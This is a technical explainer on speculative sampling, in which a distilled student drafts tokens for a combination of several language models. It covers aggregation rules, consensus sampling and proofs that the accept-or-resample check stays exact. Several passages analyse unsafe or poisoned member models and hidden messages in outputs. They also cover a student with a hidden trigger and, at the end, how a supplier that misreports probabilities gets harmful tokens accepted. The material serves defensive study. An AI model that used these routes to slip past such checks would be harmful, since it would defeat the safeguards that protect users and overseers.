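# Speculative sampling with a distilled student and a target that combines several models

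## Combining several models and sampling from them with a cheap student

Speculative sampling generates text from a large language model faster without changing the probability of any output. A small, fast model proposes the next few words. The large model checks them all at once, keeps those before the first one that fails a random test, and replaces that one. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2023) independently introduced the technique for a single large model.

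The same procedure can in principle sample from a group of models whose probabilities are combined into one distribution by a fixed rule. The combination may answer more accurately than any single member, or limit the harm that one unsafe member can do, but running it takes as much compute as running all the members. An obvious candidate for the small model is a student, a network trained to imitate the combination.

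### Generating text one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any context (the prompt plus any text after it), a model computes a next-token distribution, which gives the probability of every token in the vocabulary. To write a reply, a program draws a token at random from this distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats this with the new context until it draws a special token that marks the end. The probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it.

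The loop is slow because its steps must run one after another. The model cannot compute the distribution of the fifth token until the program has drawn the fourth. Jin (2026) notes in *Self-Orchestrating Language Models* that n tokens take n serial steps, so the waiting time grows with output length no matter how much parallel hardware is idle.

A model can score existing tokens in a single pass. Given a context and five candidate tokens, it has the input for every position, so one pass yields the next-token distribution at all five positions and at the one after them. The pass gives the probability of each candidate, but it doesn't show which tokens the model would have drawn if the candidates had been different.

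For large models and short drafts, a pass over five positions takes about as long as a pass over one. Chen and colleagues explain that when a machine serves few requests at once, it spends most of its time moving the model's parameters from memory to the processor and very little on arithmetic. It moves the parameters once per pass, whether the pass covers one position or five, and the same holds for the stored intermediate results from the earlier context. Large models also run across several chips, where the fixed delay of each message matters more than its size. This assumes spare arithmetic capacity, and Leviathan and colleagues warn that their method does not help on hardware that has none.

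### Why anyone combines models

Take k models that share a vocabulary, the member models. At a given context each produces its own next-token distribution, p1 to pk. A rule turns the k probabilities of each token into one number and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The outcome is the aggregate, written r. Averaging is the simplest such rule, and a rule can also work on the probabilities of complete outputs instead of single tokens. A vocabulary of four tokens and three members is enough to see what is at stake:

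| Member | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| p3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The first two members disagree about whether A or B is more likely and agree on the rest. The third puts most of its probability on D. It may be the best informed of the three, or it may be unsafe, with D as the first token of something harmful. We can't tell which from the probabilities alone.

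Accuracy is the older reason for combining models. In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) combined different models, and also a single model under different prompts, on a range of text-generation tasks. They report consistent gains over the best individual model. Rules that favour outputs to which every model assigns high probability, such as multiplying the probabilities, did better than averaging them.

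Combining models does not always help, though. In *When to Ensemble*, Yun, Ki and colleagues (2025) tested UniTE, an existing method that averages next-token probabilities, on a pair of models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions that the models answered directly, the pair scored half a point above its better member. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems where the models write out their reasoning, the pair scored 59.6, while the better member alone scored 74.8. Yun and colleagues trace much of this loss to differences in how the two models split words into tokens. If one model writes "Sofia" as a single token and the combination has just produced "So", that model has to continue from a fragment it would not have produced itself. Its predictions then go wrong, and the errors accumulate over a long output. When the models were combined only at suitable positions,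 the score rose to 77.6, which suggests that the problem was combining mismatched vocabularies at every token rather than combining models at all. Members with a common tokenizer avoid that particular problem.

The other reason to combine models is safety. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses dangers that inspecting an output provably cannot reveal, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture or a vulnerability planted in a long program. Comparing the probabilities that different models assign to the output can reveal such dangers, because a model that encodes a message in a picture assigns that picture a much higher probability than independent models do. An output that several models would have produced with similar probability is therefore less likely to be dangerous, even when nobody knows which models to trust.

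A plain average makes poor use of this idea. In the example, the average is (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.3), so one dissenting member raises D's probability to three times what either of the first two members gives it. Kalai and colleagues instead use the lowest probabilities that the members assign, and their algorithm, consensus sampling, can decline to answer when the members agree too little. They acknowledge that if every member produces unsafe outputs, so does the combination, and that even harmless language models may overlap very little in what they would write.

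Whatever the reason for combining models, every model has to compute its distribution before the program can draw the next token. In *Speculative Ensemble*, Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) identify this as the cause of the considerable slowdown in such systems. With three models of equal size, each token takes three times the computation of a single model. Running the models in parallel on separate machines shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation.

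### Distillation, and the choice it opens

Distillation means training a small network, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of a larger one, the teacher. Usually, the student learns from the teacher's full distribution at each position, which carries more information than the single token that comes next in a text. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring its own distribution, d, close to the teacher's. The student can also learn from complete texts that the teacher has generated.

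The teacher can also be an aggregate of several models, at least where a program can compute the aggregate's distribution at each token. The k members then have to run while the training data is being prepared. In the four-token example, suppose that training has produced the student d = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). It has learned p1's preference for A, gives C twice the probability that any member does, and gives D little.

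One option is to let the student answer alone. This takes the least compute because the members no longer run, and Chen and colleagues count distillation among the techniques that reduce waiting time with little or no loss of performance. But performance here means something like a benchmark score. A student can match its teacher's average score and still differ from it on rare prompts, and its outputs follow d regardless of r. Someone who built the combination for accuracy may accept a small gap, but it is harder to accept for someone who built it to contain an unsafe member, because any guarantee about the combination concerns the probabilities in r and does not cover a student that answers alone.

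Alternatively, the student can propose tokens and the members can check them. This is slower than sampling from the student alone, because all k members still have to run on every stretch of text, but the outputs keep the distribution r. A badly trained student slows sampling without changing that distribution. This arrangement is already common when the target is a single large model. According to *When RL Meets Adaptive Speculative Training* (2026), most current deployments train the proposing model beforehand, partly by distillation from the target, and then load it into a separate serving system.

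### Draft, check, accept or replace

In each round, the student drafts γ tokens one after another from the current context. Each member scores all γ tokens in a single pass, and the rule combines the members' distributions into r at every position. The program then checks the draft from left to right and accepts each token x with probability min(1, r(x)/d(x)), so a token always passes if r(x) ≥ d(x). With the plain average as the target, r(C) = 0.1 and d(C) = 0.2, so a proposed C passes half the time. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement from the residual distribution. This distribution is proportional to max(0, r − d), so it contains only tokens that are more probable under r than under d. In the example, D is the only such token. If the whole draft passes, the program draws one more token from r at the next position, where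 the members have already computed their distributions. Each round therefore yields between 1 and γ + 1 tokens.

In the example, the student proposes D less often than it should under the average, and the replacements make up the difference. If D is harmful, the problem is the choice of the average as the target, and checking against that target will not remove D.

The name comes from speculative execution in computer processors, where a chip does work before determining whether it is needed. Leviathan and colleagues acknowledge that blockwise parallel decoding, a 2018 method, also produced several tokens at a time, but only for greedy decoding, in which the program always takes the most probable token. *Speculative Decoding* (2022), a separate paper slightly earlier than theirs, claims the first explicit use of speculative execution for this kind of text generation. The random test with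 its replacement step is the contribution that matters here, because it preserves the whole distribution and not just its most probable token.

Both founding papers reported substantial speed-ups without using a distilled student. Leviathan and colleagues paired the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL with a 77-million-parameter version and, using ordinary random sampling, measured speed-ups of 2.6 times on translation and 2.3 times on summarization. They used existing models and suggested distillation as a possible improvement. Chen and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model to propose tokens for the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The small model took 1.8 milliseconds per token and the large one took 14.1, and generation ran 1.92 times as fast on summaries and 2.46 times as fast on code. Chen and colleagues thought that at least one form of distillation, training on complete texts from the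 target, would take too much computing to be practical at their scale.

No published experiment appears to have used a distilled student to make proposals for several models to verify. Fu and colleagues do something similar, but the proposals they check against the combined distribution come from the member models themselves. In one of their tests, the target combined three models of 1.5 billion parameters each, and one of the three made all the proposals. Generation was slightly slower than with the plain combination, at 0.92 to 0.98 times its speed. Fu and colleagues say such set-ups can lose time because of low acceptance, and using a proposer as large as each verifier probably slowed generation too. They recovered the loss by letting the members take turns proposing. A much smaller student might also recover it, provided that it imitates the combination well enough.

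### Measuring the distance between two distributions

"Well enough" needs a measure, and the usual one is the total variation distance (TV). It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TV(d, r) = ½ Σ |d(x) − r(x)|, with the sum running over all tokens x.

The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. Between the student and the first member, the differences on A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0. They add up to 0.2, and the distance is half of that, 0.1. Between the student and the third member, the differences are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.6. They add up to 1.2, so the distance is 0.6.

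TV is also the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of tokens. For the student and the third member, that set is D alone, to which the student gives 0.1 and the third member gives 0.7. The definition includes a factor of one half because any excess probability on some tokens is matched by a shortfall on others, so the sum of absolute differences counts every discrepancy twice. Some papers omit this factor. Fu and colleagues, for example, use a distance twice as large and put the one half in their formulas instead.

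In speculative sampling, the probability that a proposed token passes the check at a fixed context is 1 − TV(d, r), which is called the acceptance rate, α. The student's proposals would pass 90% of the time if p1 alone were the target, and 40% of the time if p3 alone were.

Whether a student is worth using to propose text for several members then depends on three things. The first is whether the output is exact, meaning that every text has the same probability as under the combination. The second is how often the members accept the student's proposals, especially on prompts unlike those in its training. The third is how much time the arrangement saves after including the time for the student's own steps and the checks by all k members.

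## The combined distribution that must be preserved

Speculative sampling preserves whichever distribution the program checks drafts against, so "exact" has no meaning until that target is specified. With a single large model, the target is that model's distribution, but with several models it depends on the rule that combines their probabilities and on whether that rule applies to single tokens or complete outputs. This second choice gets less attention, but it determines whether a program can check a student's draft token by token.

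### Five rules and one dissenting member

Five ways of scoring a token from its k probabilities, before the scores are rescaled to sum to 1, cover most of the proposals:

- The weighted average multiplies each member's probability by a fixed weight and adds the results. The weights sum to 1, and equal weights give the plain average.
- The normalised product multiplies the members' probabilities together after raising each to the power of its weight. For three members with equal weights, that is the cube root of p1 × p2 × p3.
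- The minimum takes the lowest probability that any member gives the token.
- The median takes the middle one.
- The consensus rule of Kalai and colleagues takes the average of the s lowest, where s is the number of members that the user assumes to be safe without knowing which they are. With s = 1 it is the minimum, and with s = k it is the plain average.

In the running example, token A has probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Its median is 0.3, and with s = 2 its consensus score is (0.1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.2. The median scores for all four tokens are (0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1), which sum to 0.8, and the consensus scores are g = (0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1), which sum to Z = 0.6. Dividing each set of scores by its sum gives the aggregates in the table. The last column shows the result for D when the third member is more extreme and assigns probability 0.97 to D and 0.01 to every other token.

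| Rule | Sum of scores | A | B | C | D | D with the extreme p3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.39 |
| Normalised product | 0.785 | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.127 | 0.244 | 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Consensus, s = 2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0.22 |

The first two members give D a probability of 0.1, but D ends above 0.1 under every rule. The average rises because p3 gives D a higher probability. Under the minimum, median and consensus rules, D's score is 0.1 before normalization. Disagreement over A and B lowers their scores, so the total falls below 1, and dividing by it raises every remaining score.

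Renormalization distorts the minimum most, even though the minimum looks like the strictest rule. In the original example it produces a uniform distribution, although no member's distribution is uniform. The extreme p3 makes the result worse. It assigns so little probability to A, B and C that D rises to 0.77, although D's score is still only 0.1. The median doesn't change. An algorithm that may decline to answer can leave the missing probability unassigned instead of spreading it over the remaining tokens, and consensus sampling does this.

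Kalai and colleagues prove that when a majority of the members is safe, the median's probability for any set of unsafe outputs is at most the sum of the safe members' probabilities for that set, divided by the safe members' overlap. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe member gives. If p1 and p2 are the safe members, their overlap is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the limit for D is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which is twice the actual value.

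The minimum is still useful for removing behaviour that only one supplier's data teaches. *Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes one model on each supplier's data and combines the models this way. It also tests a relaxed rule, the quorum, which scores a token by the q-th largest of its probabilities. For three members, a quorum of two is the median. In one test, three of four models had learned to end every reply with a joke, and each of the four had learned a different unwanted opening word. The minimum produced no jokes in 128 replies, because the fourth model gave them low probability. A quorum of three produced 104, and neither rule produced any of the unwanted opening words. But a quorum also keeps unwanted behaviour if enough members share it. With one, two and three of four models trained on bad medical advice, a quorum of three gave 1, 13 and 36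 bad answers out of 80.

Their other variant compares each member with the base model they all started from. If every member moved a token's probability in the same direction, the rule keeps the smallest change. Otherwise, it restores the base probability. Suppose p1, p2 and p3 all started from (0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1). No token's probability moved in the same direction in all three, so the rule returns the base distribution and D stays at 0.1. This variant requires a base model that is an acceptable fallback.

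Averaging or multiplying models' distributions can make a token more likely even when only one model raises its probability. Narang and colleagues show this for two models at a fixed context. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and depends on the order of comparison. The distribution with the smallest total divergence from both models is their average in one order and their normalised product in the other. If one model makes a token four times as likely as before and the other leaves its probability unchanged, the average makes it 2.5 times as likely and the product at least twice as likely. A student trained only to stay close to every member therefore learns one of these two compromises, even if its designers wanted to require agreement among the members.

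Chan and colleagues extend the result to a family of rules that runs from the minimum through the product and the average to the maximum. From the minimum up to the product, the aggregate gives an output zero probability if even one member does, while beyond the product, including at the average and the maximum, it does so only if every member does.

### Single tokens or complete outputs

The arithmetic so far concerned one token at one context. For a longer text, there are two ways to continue.

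A token-level aggregate applies the rule at every context, and the probability of a complete output is the product of the probabilities r assigns to its tokens. Fu and colleagues allow any function of the members' distributions, including functions of the logits, the raw scores that a model converts to probabilities. Contrastive decoding, for example, subtracts a multiple of a weaker model's logits from a stronger model's logits.

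A whole-output aggregate first computes the probability that each member gives to the complete output y, and only then applies the rule f:

r(y) = f(p1(y), …, pk(y)) / N, where N is the sum of f over all complete outputs.

The two aggregates are identical if every output is a single token, such as yes or no, but they can differ when outputs have two tokens. For example, suppose there are two members and three possible outputs, XU, XV and YW. Both members give X and Y probability 0.5 each as the first token. After Y, both generate W. After X, one member gives U a higher probability than V, and the other does the reverse.

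| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Minimum | Whole-output aggregate | Token-level aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X U | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| X V | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Y W | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The members agree on the probabilities for the first token, so the token-level minimum gives X a probability of 1/2. They disagree only after that token, when the rule can only divide X's half between U and V. The whole-output minimum gives X only 1/6, because neither output starting with X gets a high probability from both members.

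Neither whole-output nor token-level combination is better for every purpose. In experiments by Narang and colleagues, two models had learned to open their replies with different words and end them with a joke. Almost every reply from one model was therefore very improbable under the other, and a whole-output consensus method abstained on all 64 requests. With the token-level minimum, the disputed opening words disappeared and 305 of 320 replies ended with a joke. The comparison probably overstates how often whole-output methods abstain, because it used the strictest setting, in which only one member counts as safe.

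Token-level rules have a different weakness, which is that a limit on each token does not usefully limit a complete output. Suppose that the distributions of the running example recur at every position. The token-level minimum gives a run of ten Ds a probability of 0.25^10, while the first two members give it 0.1^10, which is about 9,500 times smaller. The gap is this large because the division at each step inflates D by a factor of 2.5, and these factors multiply. Someone who needs a guarantee about complete outputs therefore has a reason to define the target at that level.

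### The sum over continuations

For a token-level aggregate, the standard check has everything it needs, because the members' passes over the draft supply r at every position.

With a whole-output aggregate, the check needs the same quantity, the probability that x comes next after the text so far, h. Since r is now a distribution over complete outputs, this probability is a ratio of two sums:

r(x | h) = [sum of f(p1(y), …, pk(y)) over all outputs y that begin with hx] / [the same sum over all outputs y that begin with h].

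The constant N cancels, but the sums remain. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 possible sequences for the next ten tokens, and each has its own k probabilities and value of f. Chan and colleagues treat the set of outputs as unbounded, so the sum has infinitely many terms.

A member's pass does supply one sum over continuations. The probability that member i gives to the text hx, which is the product of its next-token probabilities up to x, equals the total of pi(y) over all outputs that begin with hx. When f is the minimum, applying it to these k totals gives the wrong answer. In the two-token example, both members give X a total of 0.5, so the minimum of the totals is 0.5, but the correct value is the sum of the minimums, 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The product, the median and the consensus rule also fail, because applying any of them to sums is different from summing their results.

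A program can still compute f for one finished output, since that takes only the k probabilities of that output. It can therefore accept or reject complete outputs, as consensus sampling does. In practice, it cannot decide on the third token of an answer before it has the rest. Kalai and colleagues say that nobody knows an efficient way to sample from the whole-output median.

### An experiment with physicists and authors

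In a small experiment, Chan and colleagues measured how far the two levels diverge. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 language model, two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". Each prompt serves as one member, and the product of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors.

They generated 200 completions with beam search, which repeatedly extends the highest-scoring partial texts, using the token-level product as the score. They then scored each finished completion by both the token-level product and the product of the two complete-output probabilities. The token-level score was too high for "a great guy." and too low for "Carl Sagan." The word "a" is a likely start under both prompts, so the token-level product scores it highly before later words show that the completion names nobody.

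For comparison, they scored the same 200 completions under a third prompt, "My favorite physicist and author is", which asks for the combination directly. These scores had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-output product and 0.090 with the token-level product. The second correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The size of the gap is uncertain because it comes from one pair of prompts on an old model. The token-level product also selected the 200 completions, so they all score fairly high on it, and a narrow range of scores tends to lower a correlation. The direction of the result is still consistent with the two-token example. A student whose proposals pass a token-level check reproduces the token-level product exactly, which in this case would be the wrong distribution for anyone who wanted physicists who are also authors.

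### Approximating a whole-output target

To get closer to the whole-output target, Chan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo, a method that grows many outputs in parallel and keeps a running correction for each. For members that share a tokenizer, it works as follows:

1. Start M empty outputs, called particles, with equal weights.
2. For each particle, apply the rule f to the members' probabilities of the text so far, extended by each possible token. Draw the next token in proportion to these scores.
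3. Multiply the particle's weight by the sum of the scores, divided by the score of the text before the extension. If the members disagree about how to continue, the sum is small and the weight falls.
4. When the weights have become very unequal, redraw M particles from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so that unpromising texts die out and promising ones multiply.
5. When all particles have ended, draw one in proportion to its weight.

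In the two-token example, X and Y are equally likely as first tokens. A particle that began with X has scores of 0.05 and 0.05 for its two continuations. These sum to 0.1, and the score of X alone was 0.5, so the particle's weight drops to 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. A particle that began with Y keeps a weight of 1. With very many particles, half begin with each token, so the weighted share of X is (0.5 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6, the correct value.

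With few particles, X comes out more often than its target probability of 0.167. A single particle has no alternatives to be weighed against, so X comes out half the time. Working through the possible draws gives X a probability of 1/3 with two particles and about 0.188 with ten. Chan and colleagues prove that the method converges to the whole-output aggregate as M grows and state that it is biased for any finite M. A student could draw the tokens in step 2, but the output would still be an approximation.

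Their main tests combined two prompts for the same model, with ten particles, across fifteen pairings of three models (7 to 14 billion parameters) with five tasks. The product scored higher than the average in fourteen pairings and tied in the other. On word sorting with Llama 3.1, for example, the product scored 41.2%, the average 37.5%, and the better prompt alone 37.1%. The product scored higher than the better single prompt in only eight of the fifteen pairings, and in none of the three on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

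The whole-output average allows an independent check of the sampler. Outputs drawn at random from a weighted average of members have an expected accuracy equal to the same weighted average of the members' accuracies, so it can't exceed the best member's. On school mathematics with Phi-4, the two prompts scored 15.4% and 5.3%, so their average should score about 10%, but the sampler's outputs scored 3.9%. Ten particles may have been too few for these long answers, or some sampling setting may have differed between the runs. In either case, the 33.1% reported for the product on the same task is hard to accept as reported.

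The approximation also takes more time. On a task that asks for structured data, Llama 3.1 took 0.33 seconds per answer on its own and 1.93 seconds with a token-level combination of two prompts. Sequential Monte Carlo took 4.62 seconds with ten particles and 19.54 seconds with 75.

### The average is the exception

The whole-output average escapes the problem of the sum, because adding up averages gives the same result as averaging the sums. Let the aggregate be r(y) = w1·p1(y) + … + wk·pk(y), with weights that sum to 1. Adding this over all outputs that begin with the text h gives w1·p1(h) + … + wk·pk(h), and each pi(h) is just the product of the probabilities that member i gave to the tokens of h. Dividing the value for hx by the value for h gives the next-token probability:

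r(x | h) = v1·p1(x | h) + … + vk·pk(x | h), where vi = wi·pi(h) / (w1·p1(h) + … + wk·pk(h)).

So the next-token distribution is again an average, but as the text grows, the weights shift toward members that assigned that text a higher probability. By Bayes' rule, vi is the probability that member i generated h, given that a single member generated all of it. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) gives this formula next to the token-level version, whose weights stay fixed. The pass that scores a draft also produces the products pi(h) at every position, so the standard check works.

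In the running example, suppose that the first token is D and that the three distributions are the same at the second position. They give D likelihoods of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, so the weights change from equal to 1/9, 1/9 and 7/9. The probability of another D is then 0.1/9 + 0.1/9 + 7 × 0.7/9 = 0.57, while the token-level average is still 0.3. If the first token is A instead, the probability of D at the second position is 0.17. After three Ds in a row, p3 has more than 99% of the weight.

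This property is bad for safety because once a text starts the way an unsafe member would start it, that member largely determines the rest under the whole-output average. Under the same assumption, ten Ds in a row have a probability of about 0.009, a third of their probability under p3 alone. The token-level average gives about 0.000006, because the other two members lower the probability of D at every step. With real models, the other members may lower it less than this suggests, since a model will often continue a text that it would not have started.

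The whole-output average also has a much simpler sampler. A program can pick member i with probability wi and generate the entire output with that member alone. Each output y then appears with probability w1·p1(y) + … + wk·pk(y), which is the target. Only one member runs per output, so there is little reason to check a student's draft against all k. To speed this up, the student can draft for the chosen member, which is ordinary speculative sampling with a single target.

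Choosing a member at random before each token samples from the token-level average instead. The chosen member must first process any text the other members generated, but it can do that in a single pass. Sampling from a plain average therefore doesn't require every member to compute its distribution before each token, whereas the product, the minimum, the median and the consensus rule need all k probabilities every time.

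Which average gives better text depends on how the program uses it. Malinin and Gales trained ten translation models for each of two language pairs and six speech-recognition models, with the same design but different random starting points. On the noisier of two speech test sets, single models got 14.7% of words wrong, the whole-output average 12.6% and the token-level average 11.3%. In translation, the token-level average scored only 0.2 points higher on a standard quality measure. The whole-output average beat its members here, which is compatible with the limit on its accuracy because that limit applies to outputs drawn at random, and Malinin and Gales used beam search to look for the most probable output. They suspect that beam search suits the token-level average because it decides token by token.

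The table collects the consequences for a student that proposes tokens. It assumes members with a common vocabulary.

| Rule | Level | Token-by-token verification |
|---|---|---|
| Average, product, minimum, median, consensus, quorum, contrastive | Token | Possible. One pass of each member over the draft supplies r. |
| Average | Whole output | Possible with likelihood-reweighted members, but sampling from one randomly chosen member is simpler. |
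| Product, minimum | Whole output | Not feasible. Sequential Monte Carlo approximates the target. |
| Median | Whole output | Not feasible. No efficient exact sampler is known. |
| Consensus | Whole output | Not feasible. Consensus sampling tests complete outputs and may abstain. |

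## Why accepting or resampling keeps the combined distribution exact

When the target combines several models' distributions at each token, the standard accept-or-resample check samples exactly from the combined distribution r. Leviathan and colleagues gave the short algebraic proof for a single target model, and Fu and colleagues gave it for a combined one. The proof holds however well the student imitates the combination.

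### One round in full

Let h stand for the prompt and all the text generated so far. A round with draft length γ goes as follows:

1. The student drafts γ tokens after h, and the program stores the distribution d from which it drew each one.
2. Every member scores the draft in a single pass, and the rule forms r at each drafted position and at the one after the draft.
3. The program tests the tokens in order. For each token x it draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and x passes if u ≤ r(x)/d(x), with r and d taken at x's own position.
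4. At the first failure, the program deletes that token and the rest of the draft and draws one replacement from the residual distribution.
5. If every token passes, the program draws one extra token from r.

The remaining text becomes the new h. Once the text contains the end marker, the program stops and drops anything after it.

### The proof for one token

Fix a context and a token x. There are two ways for x to enter the text at this position.

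The student may propose x, and x may pass. The first happens with probability d(x) and the second with probability min(1, r(x)/d(x)), so the two together have probability

d(x) × min(1, r(x)/d(x)) = min(d(x), r(x)).

Otherwise, some proposal fails and x comes in as the replacement. Summing the line above over all tokens gives the probability that a proposal passes, so the probability of a failure is

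1 − Σ min(d, r) = Σ [r − min(d, r)] = Σ max(0, r − d).

The first step uses the fact that r sums to 1. The program also divides max(0, r − d) by the result to get the residual distribution. Multiplying the residual probability of x by the probability of a failure therefore cancels this number and leaves max(0, r(x) − d(x)).

The total probability of x is the sum of the two routes:

min(d(x), r(x)) + max(0, r(x) − d(x)) = r(x).

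If the student proposes x too often, the first term is r(x) and the second is zero. If it proposes x too rarely, the first term is d(x) and the second is the missing r(x) − d(x).

In the running example, the student is d = (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). With the plain average as the target, the calculation looks like this:

| | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, d | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
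| Average, r | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Probability of passing | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Proposed and accepted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Added by replacement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Output | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |

With the normalised consensus rule (s = 2) as the target, r is (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). A and C are now accepted with probability 5/6, while B and D are always accepted. The accepted shares are 1/3, 0.3, 1/6 and 0.1, which add up to 0.9. The student falls short of r by 1/30 on B and by 2/30 on D, so the residual distribution gives B a probability of 1/3 and D a probability of 2/3. Resampling happens the remaining 0.1 of the time, so it adds exactly the missing 1/30 to B and 2/30 to D.

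Only the mixture of accepted tokens and replacements follows r. With the average as the target, the accepted tokens have the distribution (0.375, 0.375, 0.125, 0.125), and every replacement is a D. A program that discarded rejected proposals and tried again would therefore produce D with probability 0.125 instead of 0.3. Drawing the replacement from r would also be wrong, because D would then have probability 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16.

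### From one token to a whole text

The result extends to a complete output by induction on the length of the text. Suppose the first n tokens have the right joint distribution, which is trivially true for n = 0. It remains to show that, whatever those tokens are, the next one follows r conditioned on them. This next token can be produced in three ways.

When a token is the first of a new round, the student drafts it from the current text, and the one-token proof applies directly.

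If a drafted token is tested later in a round, all the drafted tokens before it have been accepted, so the student proposed it from exactly the current text. The random numbers used to accept the earlier tokens did not affect this draw. The proposal therefore still follows the student's distribution d, and the one-token proof applies again.

Or it may be the extra token after a fully accepted draft, which the program draws from r directly.

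The next token follows r in all three cases, so the first n + 1 tokens also have the correct joint distribution. The probability of a complete output is then the product of its tokens' probabilities under r, which is how a token-level aggregate defines it. Output lengths also have the correct distribution, because the end marker is itself a token.

The second case shows why the program has to delete the rest of the draft after a failure. When D replaces A, the student has already chosen its next token to follow A, and the members have computed their distributions for a text containing A, so neither applies to a text containing D. *SAKI* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the induction, including this step, for a target that blends two models.

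Suppose the second position has the same distributions as the example, with the average as the target. The text "D A" should then have probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With probability 0.1, D is an accepted proposal and the check continues with the next drafted token. With probability 0.2, D is a replacement and a new round begins. In both cases A follows with probability 0.3, so the probability of "D A" is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.09.

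### What the proof assumes

The program must compute r at every position it tests. Under the plain average, testing a token requires only the k probabilities that the members assign to that token. Under the product, minimum, median and consensus rules, computing any probability requires summing scores over the whole vocabulary. If a token fails the test, computing the residual distribution requires all of r and d under every rule. A commercial interface that returns only a member's few most probable tokens therefore doesn't provide enough information.

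The d in the test has to be the distribution from which the program drew the proposal. Text generators often modify a model's distribution before drawing, such as by sharpening it or removing improbable tokens. Leviathan and colleagues treat these changes as made before the algorithm runs, so d is the student's distribution after any such change, and r is likewise the target's. Sharpening the members' distributions before averaging them gives a different target from sharpening the average, and the test preserves whichever target the program computes.

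Each random number u must also be independent of the draft and of every earlier u. A later section covers how real systems break these conditions.

The student doesn't have to be good, and the student and the members can all have different designs. They only need to share a vocabulary, so that d(x) and r(x) refer to the same token. The two distributions don't have to cover the same tokens. A drafted token is always rejected if r gives it zero probability, and a token to which d gives zero probability can still be chosen when resampling.

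The proof assumes nothing about the combination rule except that r is a probability distribution. The rule can therefore change from one position to the next or depend on the text so far, as it does for the whole-output average, whose weights shift. Wei and colleagues use a weighted product of a student and its teacher. At each position, they set the weight as far toward the teacher as a limit on divergence from the student allows. Their set-up is close to a distilled student proposing for a combined target, except that the student is part of the combination and learns from the teacher rather than from the combination.

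However, a rule must fix r before it uses the proposed token. Suppose a program drops whichever member gives the proposed token its lowest probability and averages the other two. In the running example, that gives 0.4 for A, 0.4 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.4 for D. These values add up to 1.3, so they don't form a distribution that the check could preserve.

### A poor or malicious student

Most of the tokens in the output come from the student, but its proposals don't change the distribution of the text, because accepting or resampling each one keeps the combined distribution exact. So even in a system designed to contain an unsafe member, nobody has to trust the student for the output to follow that distribution.

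Suppose someone trains the student to propose D every time, so that d = (0, 0, 0, 1). With the average as the target, D is accepted with probability 0.3. When D is rejected, the replacement is drawn from the residual distribution (3/7, 3/7, 1/7, 0). This happens in 70% of cases, so A, B and C come out with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, and the output distribution is exactly r. With the consensus target, D would be accepted with probability only 1/6. The opposite attack, a student that never proposes D, also fails because the replacements restore D to its full probability.

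Hiding a trigger in the student doesn't help an attacker either. The student could behave normally on most prompts and propose harmful text when a certain phrase appears, but the proof holds for each context separately, including contexts with that phrase.

Leviathan and colleagues state the guarantee for any proposing model, mentioning one that picks tokens at random as a theoretical example, but the choice of student affects the speed. They also tried a simple proposer for their 11-billion-parameter translation model, a table of word pairs that predicts each token from the previous one alone. About 20% of its proposals were accepted, and because looking up a table takes almost no time, they estimated a 1.25-fold speedup. Every round adds at least one token, so the members never need more passes than they would without a student, but the student's own steps can make the process slower overall.

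This protection holds only if the program, or a trusted party, computes d and draws the proposals. If an outside supplier runs the student and reports both the tokens and their probabilities, the supplier can send D every time and claim that d equals r. Every ratio is then 1, so the program accepts every D.

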